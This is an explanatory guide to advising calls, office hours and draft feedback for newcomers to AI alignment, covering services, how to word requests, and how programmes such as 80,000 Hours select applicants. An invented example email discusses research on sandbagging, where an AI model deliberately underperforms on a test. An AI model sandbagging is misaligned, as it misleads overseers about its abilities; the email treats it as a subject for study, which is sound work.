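# Office hours, short advising calls and draft feedback for newcomers to AI alignment

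## What these services offer and why they exist

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI from causing serious harm. Newcomers include students, independent researchers and experienced professionals changing careers. Many of them need expert help well before anyone has a reason to employ or supervise them. For example, they may be deciding whether to take a doctorate or apply for jobs now, or they may have a draft and suspect a flaw in its argument. Several charities, two web forums and some individuals offer small amounts of this help, mostly for free.

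### Four kinds of help

Office hours are a fixed, announced time when a researcher or adviser answers questions from whoever comes or books a slot. The hosts of *AI Safety & Biosecurity Career Pivot Office Hours*, held at the coworking space Mox in San Francisco, invite people to drop by and discuss a career change. They hope visitors will leave with suitable resources, a few next steps or an introduction to someone who can help. The host of office hours commits to a time before knowing who will come, and may know nothing about a visitor until the conversation starts.

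An advising call is a single conversation, usually 30 to 60 minutes, about what the newcomer should do next, with no promise of further meetings. Arkose, a nonprofit that advised experienced machine learning professionals until 2025, reported that its calls lasted 37 minutes on average, with a range from 10 to 79, and that 96% of the people it spoke with had only one. The adviser introduced the large-scale risks from AI, related research directions to the person's expertise, discussed specific jobs or funding, and commented on any plan the person had. When it made sense, the adviser also offered to introduce the person to one of 41 experts.

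Draft feedback consists of comments on an unpublished post or paper, from typo correction to criticism of the argument. Proposal review is criticism of a planned research project, separate from any decision to fund or supervise it. The two overlap in practice. LessWrong, a forum with much writing on alignment, runs a feedback service for its authors, and *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too* extended that service to people who have an idea for a post but no draft. Asking whether an idea deserves a post is close to asking whether it deserves a project. The answer matters more for a project, because a bad project can take most of a year, while a bad post takes its author a week or two.

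All four differ from continuing supervision, the arrangement a doctoral student has with an adviser. A supervisor meets the same person for months or years, reads successive versions of the work and is partly responsible for how it turns out. FAR AI's *AI safety and alignment mentoring* describes both arrangements. Mentor and mentee first test whether they suit each other, then choose between a one-off "deep-dive" and a recurring slot for two to three months. At AI Safety Support, an Australian organisation that began work in 2020, anyone could book a call with staff, while people who wanted a mentor signed up for a separate programme and waited for a match.

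Forms of support differ even more in responsibility than in time. Justis Mills edits drafts for LessWrong, and in his 2025 notice about the service, *PSA*, he tells writers that they can discard all of his comments. He does not check what they did with them. People who receive a career transition grant from BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses and makes grants in AI safety, have to report on their work. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, they send weekly progress updates and attend structured check-ins, which may lead to a decision to change or narrow the plan. After a single advising call, a newcomer owes the adviser nothing, and the adviser has no duty to find out whether the advice was any good.

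Some services fall between one-off calls and ongoing support. Arkose offered to check in on goals that people set after their calls, and 114 people set goals. Successif, which advises experienced professionals, reports more than 400 sessions with more than 200 people, or about two each, in *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*. Nonlinear's *Career Advice for People Thinking about Starting an AI Safety Organization* offered one-off calls of 30 to 60 minutes, which could lead to ongoing coaching if the adviser and founder got on well. In all of these services, the first session still has to be useful on its own, because most people cannot count on a second.

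### Why newcomers go without feedback

Researchers inside an organisation get a lot of feedback without having to arrange it. In 2019, Saulius's full-time job as a researcher was close to writing for the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). In a comment on *JP Addison's Quick takes*, he said that his colleagues at Rethink Charity reviewed his posts, helped him choose topics and made sure he only had to worry about the writing. Kieran Greig pointed out the problem of fish stocking to him, then commented extensively on his post about it. Saulius felt that he got too much credit as the named author.

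An independent researcher starts with none of this. To get a draft read, they must find someone who knows the subject and ask for a favour. Favours use up goodwill, and newcomers have little of it to draw on. The stranger they ask can't tell whether a draft deserves an hour without spending part of that hour reading it. Many newcomers therefore never ask. They leave the draft unpublished, or publish it without feedback and learn of its mistakes from public comments. Established researchers also lose out, because they never see the ideas in the unpublished drafts.

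A standing offer makes it easier for newcomers to ask for help. Someone has already agreed to read drafts or take calls, so newcomers don't need to know that person or use up goodwill by asking. This is the main argument for every service described here, and it seems right but incomplete.

Some people remain reluctant to ask for help even when it is offered. In *Feedback available for EA Forum drafts (suspended)*, Aaron Gertler (2019) invited any user of the EA Forum to send him a draft before publishing. One commenter liked the idea but would hesitate to use much of his time, and preferred that he pass the work to a paid assistant. Gertler replied that giving feedback drained him less than other parts of his job, and recommended being less hesitant. Six years later, Justis found that LessWrong authors worried too much about whether they were using the service correctly, though its staff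 had asked only one person in four years to slow down. Both accounts suggest that hesitant people ask for too little help and that hardly anyone abuses the offer, but both men were describing their own services and could not count the people who never wrote to them.

Newcomers can instead publish their work and wait for comments, which are free and sometimes come from people whose opinion matters. But a first post by an unknown author may get no comments, and most people don't want to post about a career decision. A more serious difficulty is that a single session meets only part of the need for feedback. The people around Saulius knew his earlier work, suggested his next topic and would still be there for the post after that. A stranger who reads one draft provides the review but very little of the rest.

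Advising calls give newcomers knowledge of the field that is otherwise hard to get. Insiders can learn in casual conversation who is hiring, which research groups take beginners and which grants cover a few months of study. AI Safety Support's founders wrote in 2020 that they did not have all the answers but could probably give newcomers a better map of the career landscape, a modest aim that a half-hour call can achieve.

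### From one editor's offer to a public list

Gertler made his offer in July 2019, when he was a moderator of the EA Forum and an editor at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He would comment on ideas before they were written up, suggest large changes to a draft or mark unclear sentences, though he rarely had time for a full copyedit. With the author's permission, he also sent drafts to people who knew the subject better. By November 2020 he had helped 70 people. He asked all of them to rate their satisfaction, and the 39 who answered gave an average of 8.3 out of 10. Nearly half did not answer, and a satisfied author may still have written a poor post, so the rating is better evidence that people liked the service than that it was effective. Gertler stopped in December 2021, when he left the Centre, and referred people to a Facebook group of volunteer editors.

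Meanwhile, AI Safety Support had begun to offer the same kind of help in conversation. Besides the calls, it ran online Discussion Days twice a month, at times that suited people on different continents. Participants could present an idea in a talk or bring it to a small group for comments.

LessWrong started its feedback service in 2021. By then, free editing had existed in this small community for two years, but many members had never heard of it. In 2022, someone started an EA Forum thread titled *It could be useful if someone ran a copyediting service*, and one person replied that LessWrong already ran one. When Justis posted his notice in 2025, some readers still wrote that they hadn't known about the service.

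Many people who wanted to work on AI safety also did not know that organisations and individuals were already offering advising calls, as Bryce Robertson and Søren Elverlin explain in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* (2025). They made a list of these calls for AISafety.com, a directory of resources for people entering the field, and announced it on 21 January 2025. Robertson says that he owes his job largely to a call with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Newcomers can find the list themselves, and people in the field can send the link to anyone who asks them how to start. Members of the community can add themselves by setting up a booking page and filling in a form, and readers can review an adviser to help refine the ranking.

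### Services in 2026

The 16 March 2026 version of AISafety.com's *Advisors* page has 19 active entries and three inactive ones. A second copy with the same date adds two more: a monthly call for prospective volunteers and career advice from Gergő Gáspár, who directs the field-building organisation ENAIS. Some entries offer more than a short call. Magnify Mentoring, for example, pairs people from underrepresented backgrounds with a mentor for a series of conversations, and Impact Academy includes career coaching in a longer programme.

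80,000 Hours, the largest careers service on the list, has moved towards AI. In a May 2026 job advert, *Open position*, it describes its advisers' conversations as largely about AI safety, with a smaller share about biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas. The application form for a call takes about ten minutes, according to *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, and anybody can use the service's AI adviser without applying.

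The table below leaves out the longer programmes and the advisers on tax, grant administration and team coaching. The entries for AI Safety Quest, Probably Good, Effective Thesis, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Safe AI Germany and the two individuals are based on the descriptions on AISafety.com. Karma, which the forums use as an entry requirement, is the score a user earns from other users' votes.

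| Service | For whom | Format | Entry condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | People who want a high-impact career, especially in reducing risks from AI | Video call, often only one | Application; the service declines some |
| AI Safety Quest | Anyone who wants to help reduce catastrophic risk from AI | Call with a volunteer, who points to resources and communities | None listed |
| Probably Good | People comparing careers with a social purpose | Call | None listed |
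| Successif | Mid-career and senior professionals moving into AI risk work | Personal advising, about two sessions each | Professional experience |
| Effective Thesis | Students planning a thesis or a career | Tailored support | Being a student |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | People who want to reduce risks of astronomical suffering | Career advice | None listed |
| Safe AI Germany | Professionals in Germany moving into AI safety | One-to-one strategy advice | Mid-career or senior |
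| Gurkenglas (an individual) | People with questions on mathematics, code or alignment research | Calls, with repeat calls welcome | None listed |
| Søren Elverlin (an individual) | People with an unusual background or skill | Call | None listed |
| LessWrong | Authors of posts for the forum | Written comments on a draft or an idea | 100 karma |
| EA Forum | Authors of posts for the forum | Written comments on a draft | 200 karma |

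The same editor serves both forums, and the EA Forum's higher threshold comes from Justis's notice to its users. Some training programmes also offer bookable appointments. AI Plans, which runs alignment research teams, lists advisers for its Moonshot Alignment Program on a page where appointments open when the advisers have time.

Older recommendations still list Arkose and AI Safety Support, but neither is operating. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding, after calls with 311 professionals. An old copy of its website still advertises 30-minute calls, and a newcomer can easily land on it through a search. AI Safety Support announced an indefinite pause in *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, and the EA Forum's entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* dates the end to July 2023. A commenter on the announcement welcomed AI Safety Quest as a volunteer-run successor for several of AI Safety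 Support's main duties. Nonlinear's advice for founders is also inactive.

BlueDot offers what it calls advising as one part of its Career Transition Grants, which pay $20,000 to $200,000 to people who work full time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. The application takes about 45 minutes and requires evidence of recent work. A call with another service is a better fit for someone who wants half an hour of advice this month.

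A newcomer with a research plan and no supervisor has to look harder for help than one with a career question. Of the 19 active advisers on AISafety.com's list, 15 are labeled "Career/contribution", and anyone with enough karma can easily get written comments on a draft. None of the services in the table advertises proposal review under that name. The closest are Gurkenglas's research advice, LessWrong's comments on ideas not yet written up, and the help Effective Thesis gives students with their theory of change, which is an account of how a piece of research would lead to the effect they want.

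## Choosing a service and writing the request

Some questions don't need a session. In *Advice on Sending Cold Emails*, the machine learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer (2023) explains that if he emailed someone for help with eigenvalues, a standard topic in linear algebra, they would tell him to read Wikipedia. He does better to ask about a small detail in a niche that only the recipient understands. A commenter on Ben Kuhn's post *Tips for asking people for things* suggests a rough test, which is to ask how many people the same advice would be relevant for. If the answer is ten thousand, somebody has probably written it down already. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, for instance, has a public page of answers to questions he often gets. Newcomers can also try an AI adviser first.

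Public threads can answer the general part of a career question. In July 2025, advisers from four organisations took questions for a week in an AMA ("ask me anything") thread on the EA Forum. One person asked what people without formal qualifications could do, and admitted that the question was broad and impersonal. An adviser recommended filtering a job board for roles with no education requirement. The adviser added that it was hard to be more specific without knowing the person's background, and offered to talk one to one.

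### Matching the problem to the format

A newcomer who doesn't know what roles exist should book an advising call. In *Talk through what's happening in AI*, 80,000 Hours offers to explain which roles are hard to fill and where someone with a given background is most needed. It expects only a couple of paragraphs of current thinking, not a finished career plan. Reading beforehand helps, and its *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising* lists suitable books and articles.

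Talking to someone who does the job is also worthwhile. In *How to have high impact conversations* (2024), Michelle Hutchinson, who ran the one-on-one team at 80,000 Hours, describes how her advisers introduced people to specialists who could talk about their daily work and how they got into it. One commenter had several of these conversations and found even the generic "tell me about your career path" surprisingly helpful, because people mentioned in passing small details about who enters a field and how.

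Office hours suit questions that many visitors share. Kuhn switched to them at EAGxBoston, an effective altruism conference, and one attendee liked that people with the same general question could hear the answer together. A newcomer who can't yet phrase a question may also learn from listening to other people's questions.

The best adviser on a choice between two options is someone who knows both. 80,000 Hours gives second opinions on decisions, and its advisers welcome people with one specific question. It takes two to three weeks to reply to an application, so anyone whose job offer expires soon should give the deadline on the form, email the team, and write to someone else in the meantime. People who have chosen a direction but keep failing interviews need practice more than advice. Successif runs mock interviews and comments on application materials.

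An unclear draft should go to an editor such as Justis, who aims to reply to LessWrong authors within about a day. He says he can follow most technical submissions, but he may not know whether someone else has already done the same experiment. To find that out, or to get feedback on an untested project idea, the newcomer needs someone who works on the same problem.

Hutchinson (2020), in *Asking for advice*, thinks it is usually a mistake to ask many people at once. People who know little about a project take longer to understand it and make less useful comments, so she prefers to ask the one or two who are best placed to help. One of her readers starts with whoever is easiest to reach, such as a housemate, while an idea is still rough, and goes to an expert once it is better developed.

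### What the recipient needs to know

Kuhn received enough requests to talk at the conference to fill nearly all his free time. He declined most of them because he couldn't tell whether a conversation would be useful. One person gave only their profession and asked for 15 minutes of career advice, without saying what kind of advice they wanted or why they were asking him. Kuhn usually gives himself less than two minutes to decide what to do about an email, and a ten-paragraph message takes longer than that just to read.

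Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, has the same problem at EA Global, the main effective altruism conference series. Nanda and Jemima (2025) explain in *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG* that Nanda tries to estimate how much good he could do by helping the sender. He wants the message to include a sentence or two of background, one to three pieces of evidence that the sender is promising, the help they want, why he is a good person to provide it (unless that is obvious), and at least one concrete question. The evidence can be a personal project or a record of steady self-study. Nanda admits that this is awkward to write and can feel like bragging.

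Schaeffer is stricter and allows three sentences: who you are, why you are writing to this person, and a request they can meet in 15 minutes or less. That is enough for a single technical question, but a request for half an hour of someone's time probably needs Nanda's longer version. Neither tested his format against another. Schaeffer says his works for him and for people he has shared it with, and Nanda is describing what he likes to receive.

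### A vague request, rewritten

"Can I pick your brain about alignment?" leaves the recipient to work out what the sender wants. An adviser quoted by Fortune (2016) calls "pick your brain" far too vague, and says that when a message doesn't contain a request, she ends up writing back to ask how she can help. The replacement below and the researcher it addresses are invented. Her paper is about sandbagging, which is when an AI model deliberately underperforms on a test.

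> Subject: Choosing between two sandbagging projects by 13 November
>
> Hi Dana,
>
> I'm a data engineer with five years' experience, and from January I'm taking three months of unpaid leave to try alignment research. Since June I have reproduced the main result of your sandbagging paper on a small open model. Here is a one-page summary (link).
>
> I have to pick a project by 13 November, when I apply for computing time. In Project A, I would repeat your test on models from two other developers. In Project B, I would look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. I prefer A because I'm confident I can finish it, but it may be too close to what your group is doing.
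>
> 1. Do you know of anyone already working on A?
> 2. When you ran the original test, what took longer than you expected?
>
> Two lines by email would be plenty. If you'd rather talk for 15 minutes, I'm free after 5 p.m. UK time on 2, 3 and 5 November, or you could suggest a time. I'm also asking one other researcher about B. If you're too busy, that's no problem.

The request should take Dana about 20 minutes at most, with five to read the email and summary and 15 for a call if she prefers one.

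She can see what the decision is and when it falls from the subject line, before she opens the message. In the first paragraph, the sender describes something he has done instead of stating an interest in alignment. He also shows that he has read her paper, so she won't spend the call repeating it. She can tell from his job how technical her answer can be. A commenter on *Guidelines for cold messaging people* emailed a question to someone who studies the aerodynamics of birds, and mentioned having a PhD in physics. The reply could be very short and very helpful only because it used physics jargon.

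The second paragraph presents a decision rather than a general topic. Kuhn finds it easier to comment on trade-offs that someone has already set out than to give general tips. The sender states a preference and a doubt about it, which gives Dana something specific to correct. A high school student who wanted to interview a writer for a class project took this much further. She drafted the whole interview, including the answers, from the writer's published work and asked only for corrections. According to the commenter who told the story, the writer was delighted because it was so easy to say yes.

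Both questions are about things Dana knows and the sender can't look up. The second is about her own experience, which Kuhn says is easier to talk about than what somebody else should do. Fortune's adviser thinks one question is best. Kuhn prepared six for a call about hiring managers, but that call was with someone who had already given him a lot of advice. Three is a sensible limit when writing to a stranger.

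The questions also belong in the first message. *Guidelines for cold messaging people* originally recommended asking permission before sending a list of questions, but changed the advice after readers pointed out that this makes the recipient deal with two emails and agree to the work before seeing it.

In the last paragraph, the sender makes it easy for Dana to give a small answer or none. He suggests times instead of sending a link to a booking calendar because several readers of Hutchinson's 2020 post found such links irritating, especially from someone asking a favour, though others were annoyed when there was no link. He also tells Dana that he is writing to somebody else. In the *Guidelines* thread, two people discussed a copied email they had both received from a stranger, and one thought it rude not to have been told. Another reader worried that nobody will reply if everyone knows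 about the others, but that is less likely here because each researcher is being asked a different question.

A good final check, suggested by a commenter on Kuhn's post, is whether the recipient could plausibly answer, or name someone who can, from the message alone. Dana could do so with this email. A chatbot can help structure such an email, but UC Davis' *Cold Emailing Guide* tells students to rewrite the result in their own words.

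Writing out the request is useful even if nobody replies. 80,000 Hours asks people to fill in a preparation document before a call and reports that this has consistently been one of the most valuable parts of advising.

### Sending a draft or a project plan

The material has to fit the time on offer. Someone with 20 minutes can read two or three pages and still have time to think, so a long draft needs a note saying which section to read. For feedback on a whole project, Hutchinson writes a separate short document listing the assumptions she most wants to check, because her internal one is usually too long and assumes knowledge the reader doesn't have. When she skips this step, readers sometimes spend their time on a part that hardly matters and overlook a crucial one.

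Authors should also say how finished the work is. One of Hutchinson's readers gave detailed comments on a document, then realised at the end that it was only an incomplete brainstorm.

When Gertler reviewed drafts for the EA Forum, he asked authors what kind of feedback they wanted. For example, an author might worry about boring experienced readers with something obvious, or be happy with everything except two paragraphs. He also asked for a deadline, even an artificial one, because he could put "two weeks from today" in his task list but not "whenever". He wanted a shared document that he could comment on directly, so he didn't have to keep a separate copy.

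### Worrying about imposing

The fear of being a nuisance seems mostly misplaced when a service is set up to help. Justis, whom LessWrong pays to read drafts, says its users worry too much. Authors can send him a whole series of posts. People open the chat by accident all the time and only have to say so.

A researcher with a full-time job is in a different position, but Nanda and Jemima say that most busy people can read and decline a well-written message with little trouble, and they encourage anyone who is unsure to write. Hutchinson thinks that people are often happy to be asked, and that some hesitate to offer advice because they are so aware of how far they still have to go themselves. However, people who publish advice on how to approach them are probably more welcoming than average.

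Some people do not want to hear from strangers. In the discussion of *Guidelines for cold messaging people*, one LessWrong user asked strangers not to contact him unless he had invited it, and said that most questions belong in a public post. The author replied that the email address in question was on a personal homepage so that strangers could use it, and the user agreed that this counted as an invitation. A booking page or a standing offer of feedback is also an invitation. Without an invitation, it makes sense to start with a small request. *Maybe ask for help more?* treats a quick opinion by direct message as a smaller request than a call or comments on a draft.

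Silence usually means the person is busy. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends emailing researchers about their papers and not taking it personally if they don't answer. A rejection from an advising service is also weak evidence about the applicant, since at 80,000 Hours the decision can depend on whether an adviser happens to know of a suitable role or introduction that month.

### Using the answer

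Advice is easier to weigh when the adviser has said which parts are guesses. 80,000 Hours encourages the specialists it introduces to explain the limits of their expertise at the start and to mention when others in the field disagree with them. Some advisers may forget, so the newcomer should ask what the adviser is least sure of and who would give a different answer. When Hutchinson gets feedback on a plan, she always wants to defend it, but she takes notes and concentrates on understanding the other person's points.

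How much to trust advice depends on what the adviser could know. As an undergraduate, Jemima was planning to study in China. At her first EA Global, she asked an expert on covid and China about the plan, and the expert knew things about China that she didn't. She applied to Taiwan instead, and China stayed closed. An adviser who decides after half an hour that someone is unsuited to research has much less evidence, because that judgement depends on the newcomer's abilities, which the adviser has barely seen. An adviser's account of their own career is reliable about what happened to them, but it describes only one route that worked, perhaps when the field was smaller and easier to enter.

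Hutchinson warns against immediately changing a plan because someone who has spent little time on it found a flaw. She also warns against explaining the criticism away, and prefers to revisit it once calmer.

A newcomer can try a suggestion that takes little time, such as a weekend project, straight away. Before resigning from a job, moving country or starting a doctorate, they should get a second opinion, ideally from someone with a different employer and a different view of which research matters. It helps to give the second adviser the same facts, but not the first adviser's conclusion until the second has reached their own. If the two disagree, the newcomer can ask each of them what would change their mind. Sometimes the answer is a fact the newcomer can check by email, such as whether a research group is taking students this year.

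Afterwards, the newcomer should tell the adviser what they did with the advice. Hutchinson often hesitates to do this because it takes up more of the adviser's time, but she likes getting such messages herself, and they help her decide how much time to spend on similar requests. One of her readers sends a thank-you email with the main points and anything that has changed, such as now leaning towards a different plan. The adviser can then correct a misunderstanding before the newcomer acts on it.

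## Selecting which requests get a session

In 2020, 80,000 Hours received 909 applications for advising and held 284 calls. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. Applications grew about tenfold and calls less than fivefold, so most people who ask for a call now don't get one. Any service with more requests than slots has to decide who gets a session, who gets something that takes less time, and who is turned down.

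The yearly figures come from the review that 80,000 Hours published in September 2025. The last column divides calls by applications.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

The last column is not an acceptance rate. An application sent in December can lead to a call in January, some people apply more than once, and some have a second call. Since 2025, the number of calls may also include calls with people who never applied, because the advisers have started to invite some people themselves.

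The ratio peaked in 2021, when the team nearly tripled its calls, and has fallen every year since. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025, but it could not add advisers at the same rate. It names staffing as the main limit on its advising. It later concluded that the advertising was not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it had hoped, so part of the fall may come from applicants who are a worse fit for the service.

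80,000 Hours also raised its bar for accepting people, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, though it still expected to hold around 1,400 in 2025. According to its *Half-year update*, advisers were aiming for roughly 300 in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about 1,200 a year. People rated their calls about as highly in 2024 (6.03 out of 7) as in 2020 (5.91). The rating might have risen further if stricter selection had found people who benefit far more, though it had little room to rise.

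### Rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to take people in the order they ask, as a host of drop-in office hours does. Nobody has to review requests, and the rule works well while there are enough slots. When slots run short, it favours people who heard about the service early, and someone with a job offer that expires on Friday may wait behind someone who is just curious.

A lottery lets an advising program choose whom to help without reviewing applications. A commenter on the growth plans of the one-on-one team at 80,000 Hours suggested one to shorten the wait for a decision. People who lose have no reason to think anybody judged them, and comparing them with the winners would show what a call achieves. The same commenter proposed asking applicants to give $5 to $50 to a charity of their choice. Asking for a donation would discourage casual requests, but also some from students with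 very little money.

80,000 Hours selects through a written application with two substantive questions, one about which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing and one about which careers they are considering. The advisers look for people who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically and already know the basic ideas. They also want applicants to be interested in the organisation's priority problems and able to excel in a challenging career. After 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI in 2025, its head of advising said the team would still talk to people interested in its other top problems, but would set a higher bar for anyone not mainly interested in AI.

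80,000 Hours now uses an automated system to make the first assessment of applications. The organisation developed the criteria from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 advising calls. Where it is highly confident that the system agrees with its staff, the decision can take effect without a person reading the application. Staff review many of the other applications, and anyone can email to ask for a second look. Staff periodically check that the system's decisions still match their own, but these checks can't reveal mistakes that the staff make too.

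Successif pays a person to do similar work. *Application Scorer*, its advert for the role, offers a contractor $30 an hour to review applications for two to three hours a week. The contractor scores each application against weighted criteria, writes brief notes on edge cases and recommends an advising track for the applicant. Successif wants someone who can assess "potential, not just credentials" and score consistently, since otherwise an applicant's chances depend partly on who reviews the application. This costs Successif at most $90 a week, which is cheap if it saves a couple of hours of an experienced adviser's time.

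Advisers can also pick people to invite. The one-on-one team at 80,000 Hours tried this some years ago, and its best guess was that invitations worked less well than applications, though it was fairly uncertain. One reason was that applicants fill in a form, so the adviser knows a good deal about them before the call. The team has since returned to outreach, and offers calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. It can combine the two methods by sending invited people the same form.

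Invitations reach some people who wouldn't apply. Vaidehi's *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising* summarises a 2019 interview in which Hutchinson described an earlier study by 80,000 Hours. Staff had interviewed people who knew about its advising and seemed suited to it but had never applied. Some thought it was only for people who could get really impressive jobs, and most of these were underconfident. Others couldn't give a good reason for not applying. However, advisers can only invite people they have heard of, which favours those who already have connections.

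### Promising people and people a call would help

80,000 Hours wants to work with the people it can most help to have a great impact. That depends on both how much a person might achieve and how much a call would add, and a person can rate highly on one but not the other. A doctoral student in a leading safety group may go on to achieve a lot but learn nothing from an adviser, because her supervisor has already told her what the adviser would say. Hutchinson said in 2019 that calls were less valuable with some people who might well have an impact, because there was less to say to them.

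The commenter who suggested a lottery thought 80,000 Hours got this balance wrong. The team had said it wanted to talk to people to whom it would have useful things to say. The commenter took this to mean people who hardly needed help, and pointed to testimonials from a machine learning PhD student at Cambridge and the president of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Hutchinson replied that the useful things included guidance and introductions, so the policy should favour people who lacked them. The testimonials also described people as they were a year or two after their calls, and being a PhD student in machine learning doesn't show that someone knows anybody in effective altruism.

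Another commenter, who came from a lower-middle-class family and went to a university that isn't famous, accepted that an hour spent on someone from an elite university might achieve more, but still came away with the message that people like them didn't belong. Hutchinson's reply is a better answer to the charge that the policy aims at the wrong people than to this complaint, since the organisation does look for people who could excel in a challenging career.

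An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. An adviser has 20 slots and 100 requests. Some requests are from well-connected people with excellent CVs, some are from capable people who know nobody in the field, and the rest are from people who are curious but unlikely to do much about it. Points on an arbitrary scale represent the value of a changed plan.

| Group | Requests | Chance that a call changes the plan | Value of a change | Expected value of a call |
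|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-connected | 20 | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Capable but unconnected | 30 | 30% | 8 | 2.4 |
| Curious | 50 | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |

If the adviser picks the best CVs, all 20 slots go to well-connected people and the calls are worth 20 points in total. If she picks 20 capable but unconnected people, the total is 48. Choosing at random gives about 20.4, slightly more than choosing by CV. The best CVs belong to the people with the most valuable careers, but those careers would mostly have gone the same way without the call. A session's value is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it.

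This result depends on the numbers. If a call changed the plans of 24% of the well-connected people instead of 10%, the two strongest groups would tie. That could easily happen, for example if the adviser knew about an unadvertised job that only a very experienced person could do.

### What a short form can't show

Reaching 48 points also depends on the adviser being able to tell the groups apart. Suppose she has only a short intake form that people fill in before a session. She recognises 20 of the 30 capable but unconnected people, but mistakenly puts ten of the well-connected and ten of the curious in the same group. If she fills her slots at random from these 40 people, she can expect to talk to ten who are capable but unconnected, five who are well-connected and five who are curious. The total falls to 30 points, which is still much better than a lottery but more than a third below the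 48 points she would get with perfect information.

A longer form would help, but everyone who applies has to fill it in. At ten minutes each, the 9,444 applications of 2024 would take about 1,600 hours of applicants' time. An hour-long form would take more than 9,000 hours, mostly from people who never get a call. For this reason, *On failing to get EA jobs*, one person's account of applying for jobs and programmes in effective altruism, recommends a short first stage and longer later ones. 80,000 Hours does this, asking for extra information only after it has accepted someone.

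Improving the application questions takes less time than adding more. The adviser in the example mainly needs to know which applicants already have good advice, and she can't learn that from a CV. She could ask whom they have already talked to about the decision and what they will do if they don't get a call. Someone who answers "accept the safety job I've been offered" probably needs her less than someone who would drop the idea of working in safety.

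Advisers notice when a call turns out to be useless, but they usually don't find out when they have declined someone whom a call would have helped a great deal. Hutchinson described this problem and said that her team experimented with speaking to different groups of people to see how useful it could be to each.

A service could do this routinely by keeping a few slots for people it would otherwise turn down. In the example, the adviser could give two of her 20 slots to people drawn at random from the 60 she had ruled out. That would lower the expected total from 30 points to 28.4. She won't learn much from two calls, but after a year of monthly rounds she would have 24, enough to notice if she kept rejecting a type of person she could have helped.

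### The dispute over karma thresholds

With their thresholds of 100 and 200 karma, LessWrong and the EA Forum can select authors for feedback without anyone reading a draft first.

When LessWrong launched its feedback service in 2021, some readers asked whether the 100-karma threshold kept out the people who needed feedback most. One reader, who was below the threshold and wrote only in a private note-taking app, thought that people above it had probably already learned to write for the public, so feedback would just be a bonus for them. Another had once tried to give written feedback to everyone who entered a prize competition for alignment research, and said it had been very valuable both for the entrants and for him.

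The LessWrong team replied that 100 karma isn't much and that users can earn it by commenting. Without a threshold, it expected many requests from people who had put little work into the site or their draft, because they are the largest group. It wanted to reserve the service for more dedicated users, at least at first. Authors below the threshold could still message the team, which expected to look at any draft and give some feedback. It was especially open to researchers who had written a lot elsewhere but were new to LessWrong.

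One user with well over 100 karma doubted that their karma showed any skill at writing. They expected the service to be very useful and pointed out that even the best writers have people who read their drafts. A possible compromise raised in the discussion was to review a limited number of posts, perhaps only one, for each author below the threshold.

It is hard to say how many requests the threshold prevents. Gertler had no threshold and helped 70 people, roughly one a week, which one editor can manage. But the forums have grown, and a chatbot can now write a passable draft in a minute, so an open offer would probably attract more careless requests today. Justis reports a low rate of overuse, but this doesn't show how many requests the threshold prevents either, because it describes people who had already passed it.

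The karma threshold is a poor measure of effort for alignment newcomers. An engineer who has spent three months on an experiment but never commented on a forum has no karma, while a regular commenter who has done no research may have thousands. The rule is reasonable if people like the engineer know there is an exception for them. They can find out on the EA Forum, where a note with Justis's announcement invites anyone to contact the Forum team, though the team may be slower and give less detail. His 2025 notice for LessWrong mentions the threshold but not the exception, so a first-time author could easily conclude that there is no point in asking. Adding a sentence about the exception would fix that.

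### Turning people down

When the one-on-one team at 80,000 Hours planned to grow, one of its biggest worries was that more people would fill in the form and never speak to anyone. It aimed to speak with 1,000 people a year by 2023, and held more than 1,000 calls in 2022. Applications that didn't lead to a call grew much faster, from roughly 600 in 2020 to 8,000 in 2024.

A refusal can hurt more than the team intends. One commenter said that some people apply just after realising they are unhappy in their job or studies, and find it very hard not to read a refusal as "you are not good enough". Hutchinson, who called turning people down the worst part of her job, agreed that this was a real harm. She thought it was worse for people early in their careers, who haven't had many rejections, and for those who see effective altruism as part of who they are. Applicants also know themselves well,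 so they easily forget how little the reviewer knows about them.

Rejection may also slow people down. 80,000 Hours rejected the current head of advising when he applied while organising a university group. He says that some of the rejections he got while looking for impactful work stalled his job search and probably delayed his career substantially. He still recommends applying to anyone who isn't too worried about rejection, because the form takes ten minutes and the questions are worth answering anyway. That is good advice for most people, but those who worry about rejection also tend to underrate themselves, and some of them would gain a lot from a call.

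80,000 Hours changed what it tells rejected applicants in response to criticism. It used to say that everyone reading the page had what it takes to lead a high-impact career. A commenter found this falsely cheerful and suggested explaining how little information the reviewers had. Hutchinson rewrote the text to mention that chance plays a part in the decision and that the team might be wrong about whom it can help.

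She also wrote that the team read every application individually. 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* still included that sentence in November 2025, although according to another answer on the page, an AI system could decide some cases without human review. The organisation had removed the sentence by September 2026. This was the right correction, because if nobody read an applicant's form, the applicant should learn that from the service.

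A rejected applicant should also get something useful. 80,000 Hours often suggests another person to talk to, offers resources such as a free book, and lets people apply again. Its AI adviser is open to everyone. *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who had been disappointed not to get a call and was glad to have the AI adviser.

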